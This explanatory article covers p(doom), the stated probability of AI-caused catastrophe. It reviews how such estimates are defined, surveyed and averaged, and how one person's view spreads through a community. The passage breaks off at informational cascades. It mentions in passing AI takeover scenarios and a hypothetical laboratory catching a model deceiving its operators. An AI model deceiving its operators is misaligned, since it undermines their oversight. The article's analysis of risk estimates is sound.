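# Individual p(doom) estimates and whether one person or organisation can move the collective estimate

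## What a p(doom) is and what it means to shift a community's estimate

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X. Published estimates range from almost zero to above 99%. Surveys and forecasting projects combine many people's answers into an aggregate, such as the median answer of several thousand researchers. Whether one scientist, company or campaign group can shift an aggregate depends partly on what the individual numbers mean.

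A p(doom) is a subjective probability. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, a figure of 20% expresses how strongly someone expects doom, not how often it happened in some set of past cases. Someone can think catastrophe 40% likely and also think that people could still prevent it, although, as a reader of the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* pointed out, the word "doom" makes it easy to misread the number as the probability that doom is inevitable.

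The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and the future of AI. Tyler, a sceptic, argued there in 2010 that anyone curious about p(doom) should be wary of asking what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because it raised money to save the world and so had a motive to exaggerate. There is little record of the term after that until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a written discussion with MIRI. It reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the dangers, and by 2024 an Australian rock band had a record label called p(doom) Records.

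### Event, deadline and conditions

People give p(doom) estimates for different events. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed some of them: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) or superintelligence. Two estimates can be compared only if both speakers specify the event, the deadline and the conditions.

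When people mean different events by "doom", their estimates can hide an agreement or suggest one that doesn't exist. One of King's readers imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5%, and thinks AI is worth building. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, when he thinks they are 95% likely to be disempowered and accepts that as a trade-off. Another proposal in the discussion of *Taboo P(doom)* would split doom into at least four outcomes, because humans might survive in a future that wastes most of its potential, or die out and leave something of value behind.

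The same belief about AI risk gives a different p(doom) depending on the deadline. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 0.5% chance of ending humanity every year. The probability over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, about 5%. Over a hundred years it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 39%. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so on his view most of the danger falls before mid-century. Others expect a slower disaster, so their two figures would be much further apart.

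Conditions matter because doom from superintelligence requires someone to build it. If A is the event that someone does so this century, then

P(doom) = P(doom | A) × P(A) + P(doom | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A person who thinks A is 50% likely, gives a 60% chance of doom if it happens and neglects the remainder arrives at 30%. So does a person who is sure of A and puts doom at 30% given A. They agree on the total and on neither of its parts, and news that superintelligence was close would move the first person's figure to 60% and leave the second person's alone.

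The table gives ten people's figures with their own descriptions. Seven rows rest on interviews and posts reproduced in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yann LeCun's words come from Axios's September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The figure for Yudkowsky, who dislikes giving one, comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where Grey and Segerie (2025) compiled a list for a textbook on AI safety.

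| Person | Figure | Event, deadline and conditions | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom; no deadline | Undated; quoted September 2026 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction from badly made AI, within a year of roughly human-level AI | 2011 |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | Her own death from AI before 2100 | 2023 |
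| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | About 20% | "it turns out catastrophic"; no deadline | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | September 2025 |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI systems wipe everyone out; "undefined time period" | 2024 |
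| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70% | "AI doom"; no definition or deadline | 2023 |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Above 80% | "my p(doom)"; no definition or deadline | 2023 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | Above 95%, in lists | Doom; the list gives no deadline or condition | Undated |

Lists of this kind circulate widely, and most of them omit the third column. Grey and Segerie print "46%" beside Christiano's name without saying what event it refers to, though they warn below their list that definitions differ and that many of the people named gave no time frame. One much-read list dates Legg's 2011 answer to May 2025, when an editor looked up the page. The same list gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the funder Open Philanthropy. But in 2022 he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who, assuming very powerful AI arrives soon, put the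 odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. A reader who took the lists at face value could easily conclude that the community's opinion had moved when only the way it was recorded had changed.

### One person, several numbers

Christiano, who invented a standard method for training language models on human feedback, published a breakdown of his views on 27 April 2023, after people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. He distinguished between dying and having a bad future, and between dying because of AI and dying of something else during the upheaval AI brings.

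Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. By takeover he meant that the world comes to be governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, which need not kill anyone. Of the 22 points, 15 were for systems that humans build and 7 for still smarter systems that those systems build later. He put the probability that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave 46% to his broadest category, that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. That total includes the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths from other causes, and another 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

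These figures already account for the efforts he expected people to make. When asked what would happen if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, he raised his 15% estimate for human-built systems to about 50%. A reader who was more pessimistic about the technical problem put the probability of catastrophe above 95% if society's response was inadequate, so nearly all of that reader's uncertainty was about the response.

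Only Christiano's 15% estimate had much to do with his work, and he advised against deferring even to that. He might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence, and he told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit. So a respondent's answer can change by thirty points between two surveys without new evidence or arguments having persuaded him.

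Press coverage of one podcast interview that spring shows how a set of estimates like this gets reduced to a single number. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put Christiano's estimate at 50%, but he had said that the chance of doom might approach 50/50 shortly after AI systems reach human level. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of a different range from the same interview, a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. A survey of expert opinion could defensibly list Christiano at 15, 20, 22, 46 or 50%.

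### The case against the number, and for it

King thought the ambiguity bad enough that people worried about AI should drop the term. He also argued that explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, so using them to support a claim that already sounds odd gives listeners a reason to dismiss both. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change, he said, persuaded the public without leading on such figures. His other complaint was that a high p(doom) had become a badge of membership, which gives people a motive unrelated to evidence for stating one. In the LessWrong thread *When people ask for your P(doom), do you give them your inside view or your betting odds?*, one respondent admitted that he often gives a "signaling answer", partly to start an interesting conversation. He then listed 15% for most humans dying at the same time as he does and 80% for humanity being wiped out within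 a few hundred years.

Yudkowsky, whom many people credit with the concept of p(doom), rejects it. In remarks collected in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objected that the figure ought to depend on what people do, that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, and that most people who are asked for a number have had no training in calibration, which means giving 70% to things that happen 70% of the time. He doubted that a percentage could accurately express his own rough intuitions, and he compared the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

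The web page for his and Soares's book also calls a single probability "defeatist". One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. If most people hold the second view but everyone takes their figures to mean the first, If Anyone Builds It argues that the pessimism could help cause a preventable disaster. The page says people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers like baseball cards, but it still prints a long list of them to show that experts across the field are reporting an emergency.

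Defenders of the number mostly concede that it is vague but say that words are vaguer. "Probably" and "a serious risk" mean different things to different people, so the post that reproduces Yudkowsky's remarks recommends giving ranges, with separate figures for doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and for doom overall. Readers of the post also questioned Yudkowsky's replacement question, asking whose policy he had in mind and what residual chance of extinction would count as preventing it. Withholding a number can also mislead. In the discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader complained that when authors state only a cautious lower bound, such as "at least 10%", others anchor to the lowest figure the author finds reasonable and don't learn the actual estimate.

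Giving numbers can also bring a disagreement into the open. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated regulation with the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. The host found that this gap accounted for most of their differences over policy. The thousandfold difference made it clear to the audience what the argument was about, which a gap between 30% and 70% might not have done.

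The 2026 LessWrong post *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* tries to define the number precisely with a thought experiment. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world with a wheel that lands on "lose" with probability p and on "win" otherwise. If winning is worth W and losing is worth L, then for a person whose own probability of doom is q, spinning has an expected value of (1 − p)W + pL and refusing has an expected value of (1 − q)W + qL. Since W exceeds L, that person should spin when p is below q and refuse when p is above it. The p at which a person switches from spinning to refusing is that person's p(doom). This works only if winning is worth as much as the ordinary future without doom. If winning also brought a cure for ageing, people would be tempted to spin at a p above their q. The person must also say what counts as losing. According to the post, Elon Musk, for example,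 regards a permanent loss of human control without extinction as a good outcome.

The objections apply most strongly to comparing bare figures from different people, and less to following one question over time. If the same kind of people answer the same wording every year, their answers to a vague question can still show a change, provided they keep reading it the same way. That condition may not hold for p(doom), a term that went from a website's comment threads to the newspapers in 2023.

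### From individual answers to an aggregate

Anyone who combines many answers also needs to know how far each person has already taken the others into account. An independent impression is the probability a person would give from their own reasoning alone. *Independent impressions* (Michael Aird, 2021) explains that it can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they believe what they believe. An all-things-considered estimate does count that fact, and gives more weight to people whose judgement seems trustworthy. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to April 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias lamented the lack of a word for what people thought before they factored in others' opinions. Yudkowsky suggested the phrase that caught on. The line is not always sharp. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether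 something counts as an impression or a belief if one person looked it up recently and another half remembers looking it up. Hinton has given both kinds of figure, and his all-things-considered one is lower because it allows for colleagues who are less worried.

For one person who wants to be right, the all-things-considered estimate is usually the better guide, but averaging such estimates can make the group's answer worse. Suppose one researcher's independent impression is 10% and another's is 50%, for an average of 30%. If the second researcher hears the first one's estimate, moves halfway towards it and reports 30%, the average drops to 20% because the first opinion is now counted twice. A well-known person's estimate can be counted hundreds of times if everybody has heard it.

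Organisations produce community estimates in three main ways. In a survey, they put the same question to many members of a defined group, usually once and in private, and report the median or the mean. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A forecasting panel is smaller. The organisers choose the members, often pay them, and may have them exchange arguments and revise their answers over weeks or months. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone who signs up can forecast at any time, and the site continuously combines the forecasts into one.

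Forecasting platforms usually encourage accuracy by scoring their users or letting them win and lose money, but neither method works for extinction. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* explains that a bet on extinction is worthless to the winner, and that a forecaster who always enters zero rises up the leaderboard while humanity survives and can't be penalised if it doesn't. *Betting on AI risk* adds that a market needs a result its participants can identify and a way to settle it, which is hard to arrange even for lesser catastrophes. Events don't correct surveys and panels either, but their respondents have less to gain from gaming a score.

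### Four ways an aggregate can move

A person or organisation's influence on a community's aggregate p(doom) is A − A₀, where A is the current aggregate and A₀ is what it would have been if that actor had not spoken or acted. Nobody can observe A₀ directly, so a rise in A after a famous warning is not yet evidence that the warning caused it.

The smallest influence an actor can have on a community's estimate is to change their own answer. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) had gone from about 20% to above 80% in two years. If he answered the same survey before and after, his entry rose by about sixty points, and the effect on the collective estimate depends on how many others answered and how the answers were averaged.

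An actor can also persuade others. If the actor's arguments convince people, their independent impressions change, and they may pass the arguments on. If people defer to the actor's standing, only their all-things-considered estimates change, and those may change back when someone of equal standing says the opposite. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a survey that collects only one number from each person.

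Actors who never mention a probability can move the aggregate by changing the world or revealing something about it. For example, a company might release a system far more capable than people expected, a laboratory might catch a model deceiving its operators, or governments might agree on limits that reduce the danger. In the discussion of King's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader stressed that p(doom) can rise or fall dramatically depending on what humanity does about the risk. Credit is difficult to assign because a new model or an accident often changes many people's views at once (a common shock), and anyone who happened to issue a warning in the same month can look influential. The company that released the model has influence in the sense of A − A₀, but only to the extent that a rival would not have released something equally startling before the next survey.

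Lastly, organisers can change whom they ask or how they word the question. They may invite safety researchers along with other computer scientists, replace "extinction" with "extinction or severe disempowerment", or add a deadline. The person who saw a constant 0.5% risk each year would answer 5% to a question about the next decade and 39% to one about the next century.

One actor can move the community's estimate by changing their own answer, persuading others, or acting in a way that alters the risk or the evidence, as long as the change would not have happened without them. Using a new sample or rewording the question does not count, because the organisation that runs the survey can change the figure that newspapers print this way without changing what its respondents believe.

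## What a single answer does to a median, a mean and other averages

How much one person's answer changes a community's p(doom) depends on how many people answered and which average the organisers report. For example, suppose nine researchers answer a survey with estimates of 0.1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50%.

### Four averages of the same nine answers

Call the answers p₁ to pₙ in ascending order. The mean is their sum divided by their number:

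mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The nine answers add up to 97.1, so the mean is about 10.8%. Seven of the nine answers are below the mean, because the answer of 50% makes up more than half of the total.

The median is the middle answer, which here is p₅, or 5%. (With an even number of answers it lies halfway between the two in the middle.) A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It leaves out the k lowest and the k highest answers and averages the rest:

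trimmed mean = (pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k).

If k is 1, the 0.1% and the 50% drop out and the trimmed mean is 6.7%.

The geometric mean of odds is less familiar. The odds of an event are o = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To pool several people's odds, multiply them together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and pooled probability = G / (1 + G).

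For the nine researchers, the geometric mean of the odds, G, is about 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, and converting the result back to a probability gives the same answer, and forecasters often describe the method that way.

If the most worried researcher goes from 50% to 99%, the mean rises from 10.8% to 16.2% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the least worried researcher goes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, a thousandfold fall, the mean drops by only about 0.01 percentage points. But the geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of 1,000^(1/9), about 2.15, which lowers the pooled probability from 4.0% to 1.9%.

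A respondent's leave-one-out influence is the aggregate with their answer minus the aggregate without it. For the mean, this is (pᵢ − m) / n, where pᵢ is the person's answer and m is the mean of everybody else's. The table shows this influence for the two researchers at the extremes, and the effect of the two changes of mind.

| Average | Original answers | Top answer rises to 99% | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Influence of the 50% respondent | Influence of the 0.1% respondent |
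|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | +4.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | +2.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.6% | 1.9% | +1.3 points | −2.3 points |

The optimist has more influence than the pessimist on the geometric mean of odds, and much less on the mean. The trimmed mean doesn't change when the top respondent goes from 50% to 99%, but it falls by 2.2 points if that person never takes the survey, because the 20% answer then becomes the highest and is trimmed instead.

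Leave-one-out influence is a narrow version of the previous section's A − A₀, because it removes only a person's own answer and holds everyone else's fixed. If the researcher at 50% had persuaded two colleagues to move from 5% to 20%, their higher answers would remain in the calculation after the researcher's own was removed.

### One answer among 1,321

A single answer matters far less in a large survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 1,321 people answered the general extinction question in the 2023 wave, with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. If one of them had gone from 5% to 95%, the mean would have risen by 90/1,321, or about 0.07 percentage points, and the median would not have moved. That rise is much smaller than the mean's standard error, the uncertainty due to chance in who took part, which was about 0.6 points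 because the answers had a standard deviation of 23 points.

Each member has more weight in a smaller group. The same switch would have moved the mean by 0.6 points among the 149 people who answered the question in 2022, and by 1 point in a panel of 88, which is how many superforecasters took part in that year's existential risk tournament.

Raising the 2023 mean by one point requires adding 1,321 percentage points across all the answers. Fifteen people going from 5% to 95% would do it, and so would 132 people each going up by ten points, wherever they started. The effect of a change on the median depends on where people start. Dan Hendrycks's move from about 20% to above 80% would leave a median of 5% unchanged, since he was above it before and after.

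### Round numbers

People asked for a p(doom) usually give round numbers, which is reasonable if their opinions have no more than half a significant digit, as Paul Christiano said of his. The answers therefore cluster at 0, 1, 5 and 10%, with few in between. A median can stay at one of these values while many opinions change, then jump to the next when a handful of people switch from one value to the other.

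In an invented survey of 101 people, 12 answer 0%, 16 answer 1%, 25 answer 5%, 20 answer 10% and 28 answer 30%. The median is the 51st-lowest answer, which is 5% because 53 people gave 5% or less. If three people move from 5% to 10%, only 50 remain at or below 5%, and the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises from 11.7% to 11.8%.

If instead all 28 people at 30% answer 90%, the median stays at 5% while the mean rises to 28.3%. The median also stays at 5% if all 16 people at 1% move up to 5%. To bring it down to 1%, 23 people would have to fall from 5% to 1%, because the middle person in this survey is near the top of the group who answered 5%. A speaker who won over three waverers could therefore double the median and claim to have doubled the community's p(doom).

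Something similar happened in the real survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question. The 2024 paper gives the means and medians, and the peer-reviewed version, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in 2025, gives the share of respondents to each wording who answered 10% or more.

| Wording of the 2023 question | Answered 10% or more | Median | Mean |
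|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, with no deadline | 47% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, with no deadline | 51% | 10% | 19.4% |

The share of people who gave 10% or more differs by six points between the first two wordings, but the median is the same. Between the second and third wordings, the share differs by only four points, but the median doubles. Someone who saw only the medians would find no difference in the first case and a large one in the second. (The text of both versions of the paper describes these people as giving more than 10%, but the charts are labelled "10% or higher", and only the charts' label fits a median of exactly 10%.)

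For the general extinction question, the median would have reached 10% if around 40 more of the 1,321 respondents (about 3%) had answered 10% or above. One energetic person or organisation might persuade that many, if they happened to reach respondents who would otherwise have answered below 10%. Lowering the median would probably have been harder. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents quit before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

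### The dispute over which average to use

Researchers who study how to combine forecasts call the mean a linear pool. For a yes-or-no event, their logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes these as by far the two most studied methods, and interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. That interpretation comes from Bayes' rule, by which new evidence multiplies a person's odds, so independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale.

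The geometric mean of odds also preserves differences among small probabilities, which the ordinary mean nearly erases. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) compares a pair of answers of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The means are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower answer in the second pair is a tenth of the lower answer in the first. The geometric means of odds are 3.2% and 1.0%. Anyone who thinks the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand reflects real knowledge has a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

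After averaging, many forecasting researchers would move the pooled figure further from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with an example in which two experts start at 50% and each moves to two-thirds, or odds of 2 to 1, after seeing evidence. Any average of their answers is two-thirds, which is right if they saw the same evidence. If their evidence was independent, the odds should multiply to 4 to 1, or 80%, so the average is too low. The usual correction, called extremizing, is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1. In this example, γ = 2 gives 80%.

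The right factor depends on how the pieces of evidence are related. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of two experts who each see one toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. An expert who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. Someone who knew that both tosses came up heads would put it at three-quarters, rather than the 80% that comes from multiplying the two experts' odds.

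Extremizing has a good record on questions that have been resolved. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites two 2014 studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) offers a partial explanation. In its model, extremizing doesn't always help, but a small amount is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to worsen it.

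For p(doom) the trouble is deciding which way to push. The 2015 paper defines extremizing as a move away from 50%, which would make any figure below 50% smaller. The argument from separate evidence supports a move away from the prior, meaning the probability people had before they saw their evidence. The two agree only if the prior was 50%. If s is the log-odds of the prior and L is the average log-odds of the answers, the extremized figure has log-odds of

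s + γ(L − s).

The nine researchers' geometric mean of odds was 4.0%. Extremizing with γ = 1.5 lowers this to about 0.9% if the prior is 50%, but raises it to about 7.9% if the prior is 1%. It rises with the lower prior because, on this view, most of the researchers had found reasons to worry and their reasons should add up. Nobody has established what the prior for human extinction from AI should be, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about that prior.

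AI researchers may also not have much separate evidence. They read many of the same papers and hear the same famous warnings, and their all-things-considered estimates already take one another's opinions into account. The more their evidence overlaps, the weaker the case for pushing the pooled figure away from 50%. If people exaggerate, it may even be right to pull the figure back towards 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* shows that for two people with independent evidence who both overstate their log-odds by a factor k, the correct γ is 2/k. At k = 2 this gives the plain geometric mean of odds, and at k = 4 it halves the average log-odds. Isaac King complained that a high p(doom) had become a badge of membership, which, if true, would be a reason to suspect this kind of exaggeration.

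The plain mean has defenders too. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1993 judgement by the forecasting researchers Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do as well as more complex methods or better. The paper also explains that simple averages do worse when two experts share a prior, because averaging their forecasts counts the prior twice and leaves the result too close to it.

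The best argument for the median is that some survey answers are careless, wildly overconfident or based on a misunderstanding of the question. The 2023 survey asked how many years it would take before there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation. In Adamczewski's tables, the median answer is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000. The survey team had recorded "never" as 100 million years, and fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean. A probability can't exceed 100%, so one person's p(doom) can shift the mean of n answers by at most 100/n percentage points. But with the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other 1,320 people answer, unless one of them answers 100%, in which case the formula has no value.

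People who answer 0% may not be certain. In a part of the survey about the causes of AI progress, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. In the extinction data, AI Impacts would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent. It points out that this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean. It would matter a great deal for the geometric mean of odds. If a tenth of respondents wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.1 percentage points and divide the geometric mean of odds by about 2.5.

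Analysts can make the geometric mean of odds less sensitive to very extreme answers by replacing them with milder ones, a method called winsorizing. Raising the lowest of the nine answers from 0.1% to 1% increases the pooled figure from 4.0% to 5.2%. Adamczewski rejects winsorizing for headline results because the choice of limit is subjective and massively affects the outcome, but he did use it to criticise the mean. In the survey's data on when machines will match humans, the mean was roughly what the geometric mean of odds would be if every answer below 10% were raised to 10% and every answer above 90% were lowered to 90%. He considered this an extreme amount of distrust to build into an average, especially as some of the questions had asked for dates at exactly those two probabilities.

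He chose the median, but with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, and he called the mean a reasonable option. He chose it mostly for convenience, because the median gives the same curve whether one averages the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

The median resists odd answers, but it also fails to reflect sincere changes of mind far from the middle, which limits its use for measuring influence. A trimmed mean reflects more of these changes while still leaving out the most extreme answers. Grace and colleagues used a test based on trimmed means to check whether researchers' expected dates for human-level AI had really moved between 2022 and 2023, though their headline figures for extinction are medians and means.

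### Why no scoring record can settle it

Researchers can settle which averaging method works best for elections or commodity prices by applying each one to thousands of old forecasts and seeing which came closest to what happened. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

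The method that gives the lowest number would always get the best Brier score on extinction, just as a forecaster who always enters zero does best on a prediction platform's leaderboard. If humanity survives, the nine researchers' mean of 10.8% scores 0.0116, their median 0.0025, their geometric mean of odds 0.0016 and the version pushed away from 50% less than 0.0001. Survival would be weak evidence about whether the true risk had been 1% or 10%, since humanity would probably survive in either case.

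Researchers could instead choose the method that does best on questions that resolve and trust it for extinction as well. This assumes that people's evidence overlaps to the same degree on both kinds of question and that their errors are similar. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and that small changes of wording can shift their answers considerably. A factor γ tuned on practised forecasters predicting next year's events may be quite wrong for them. The general extinction question also has no deadline, so even if humanity survives to 2100 or 3000, nobody will be able to score the answers.

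## How one person's opinion spreads, and how its influence can be measured

Leave-one-out influence holds everybody else's answers fixed. But a well-known researcher's p(doom) can change colleagues' answers, and those colleagues talk to other people. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of this process in 1974, in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, usually including themselves.

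### Repeated averaging

Let Tᵢⱼ be the weight that person i puts on person j's estimate, with each person's weights adding up to 1. If pⱼ(t) is person j's estimate after t rounds of conversation, then

pᵢ(t + 1) = Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + Tᵢ₂p₂(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t).

Suppose A is a famous researcher who gives a weight of 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.1 each to those of B and C. B and C each give 0.5 to A and 0.5 to themselves. A starts with a p(doom) of 50%, and B and C start with 5%.

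| Round | A | B and C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 41% | 27.5% | 32% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| Eventually | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.1% |

The final figure is a weighted average of the three starting estimates, and the weights, s_A, s_B and s_C, measure each person's long-run influence. One round of conversation doesn't change where the group will end up, so these weights must give the same result before and after a round. That is true for every possible set of starting estimates only if s = sT, where s is the row of influence weights and T is the table of listening weights. Mathematicians call s the left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. For A, the equation is

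s_A = 0.8s_A + 0.5s_B + 0.5s_C.

The three influences add up to 1, so s_B + s_C = 1 − s_A. This gives 0.7s_A = 0.5, so A's influence is 5/7, or about 0.71. B and C have 1/7 each. The group therefore settles at 5/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 5%, or about 37%.

Each term on the right-hand side of the equation is a listener's influence multiplied by the weight that listener gives to A. People are therefore influential if other influential people listen to them. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a related calculation.

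A also has more influence the less A listens to the others. If A gave a weight of only 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.25 to each of the others, A's influence would be 0.5 and the group would settle at 27.5%. If A ignored everyone else, the group would end up at A's 50%.

If A had kept listening but said nothing, B and C would have stayed at 5% and A's estimate would have gradually fallen to 5% too. A's influence on the group is therefore about 32 percentage points by the definition A − A₀. The leave-one-out method, applied to the starting answers, gives an influence of 15 points on the mean and zero on the median.

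In DeGroot's model, the estimates converge if everyone's opinion can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion. Two people who each fully adopt the other's latest estimate will swap numbers forever. Researchers' actual p(doom) estimates have not converged, perhaps because the optimists and pessimists barely listen to each other, or because people keep going back to their own reasoning. The model is therefore more useful for identifying who has influence than for predicting agreement.

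### When a large group finds the truth

The economists Golub and Jackson (2010) showed in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that this kind of averaging leads a large group to the right answer if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero as the group grows.

The result assumes that there is a true value, and that each person starts with that value plus an error. It assumes the errors are independent and average out to zero, and that nobody is almost perfectly informed at the start. It also assumes that people get no further evidence, never change how much they trust one another, and don't allow for hearing the same information twice. If one person's influence stays at 0.1 as the group grows, a tenth of that person's error remains in the group's answer, but if everyone's influence shrinks towards zero, the errors cancel.

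In a network where attention is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contacts. For example, a field might have 1,321 researchers, the number who answered the general extinction question in 2023. One is in contact with all the others, and each of the others has ten more contacts. The well-connected researcher's influence is 1,320/15,840, or one-twelfth, which is 120 times anyone else's. That influence would still be one-twelfth if the field doubled in size and kept the same pattern of contacts.

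A small group can have the same effect as one famous person. Suppose the truth is 5% and everyone believes it except ten famous people, who say 50%. If everyone else gives those ten a combined weight of at least a tenth, their own estimates will be at least 9.5% after one round. The ten can bring the others back down only if they first give weight to the others' estimates, and Golub and Jackson show that even then, estimates return only part of the way to 5%. They also show that how quickly a group reaches agreement is unrelated to whether it agrees on the truth.

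Estimates of p(doom) probably do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The researchers' evidence overlaps, so their errors are probably not independent, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. The "true value" is also hard to define for an event that can happen only once; the best candidate may be the estimate that someone would reach after pooling all the researchers' evidence. Finally, the theorem is about groups that grow without limit. In a group of fifty, giving extra weight to a member who has studied the problem more carefully than the rest can make the group more accurate.

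Many AI researchers may have had no p(doom) at all until they heard someone else's. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies how opinions spread when some people start without one, and finds that the group's final estimate may reflect only a fraction of the available evidence. An opinion's weight is roughly proportional to the number of people who hear it before any other, with well-connected people counting for more. In a group of 100 people with equally many contacts each, suppose that A starts at 50%, one other person starts at 5%, and 79 of the remaining 98 hear A's view first. A's opinion then gets about 80% of the weight, and the group ends up near 41%. Someone who reaches people before they have thought about the question can therefore have far more influence than someone who has to change their minds.

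### Copying decisions

People often see what others have decided but not how strong their evidence was. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this can produce an informational cascade, in which each newcomer reasonably copies earlier decisions and ignores their own evidence.

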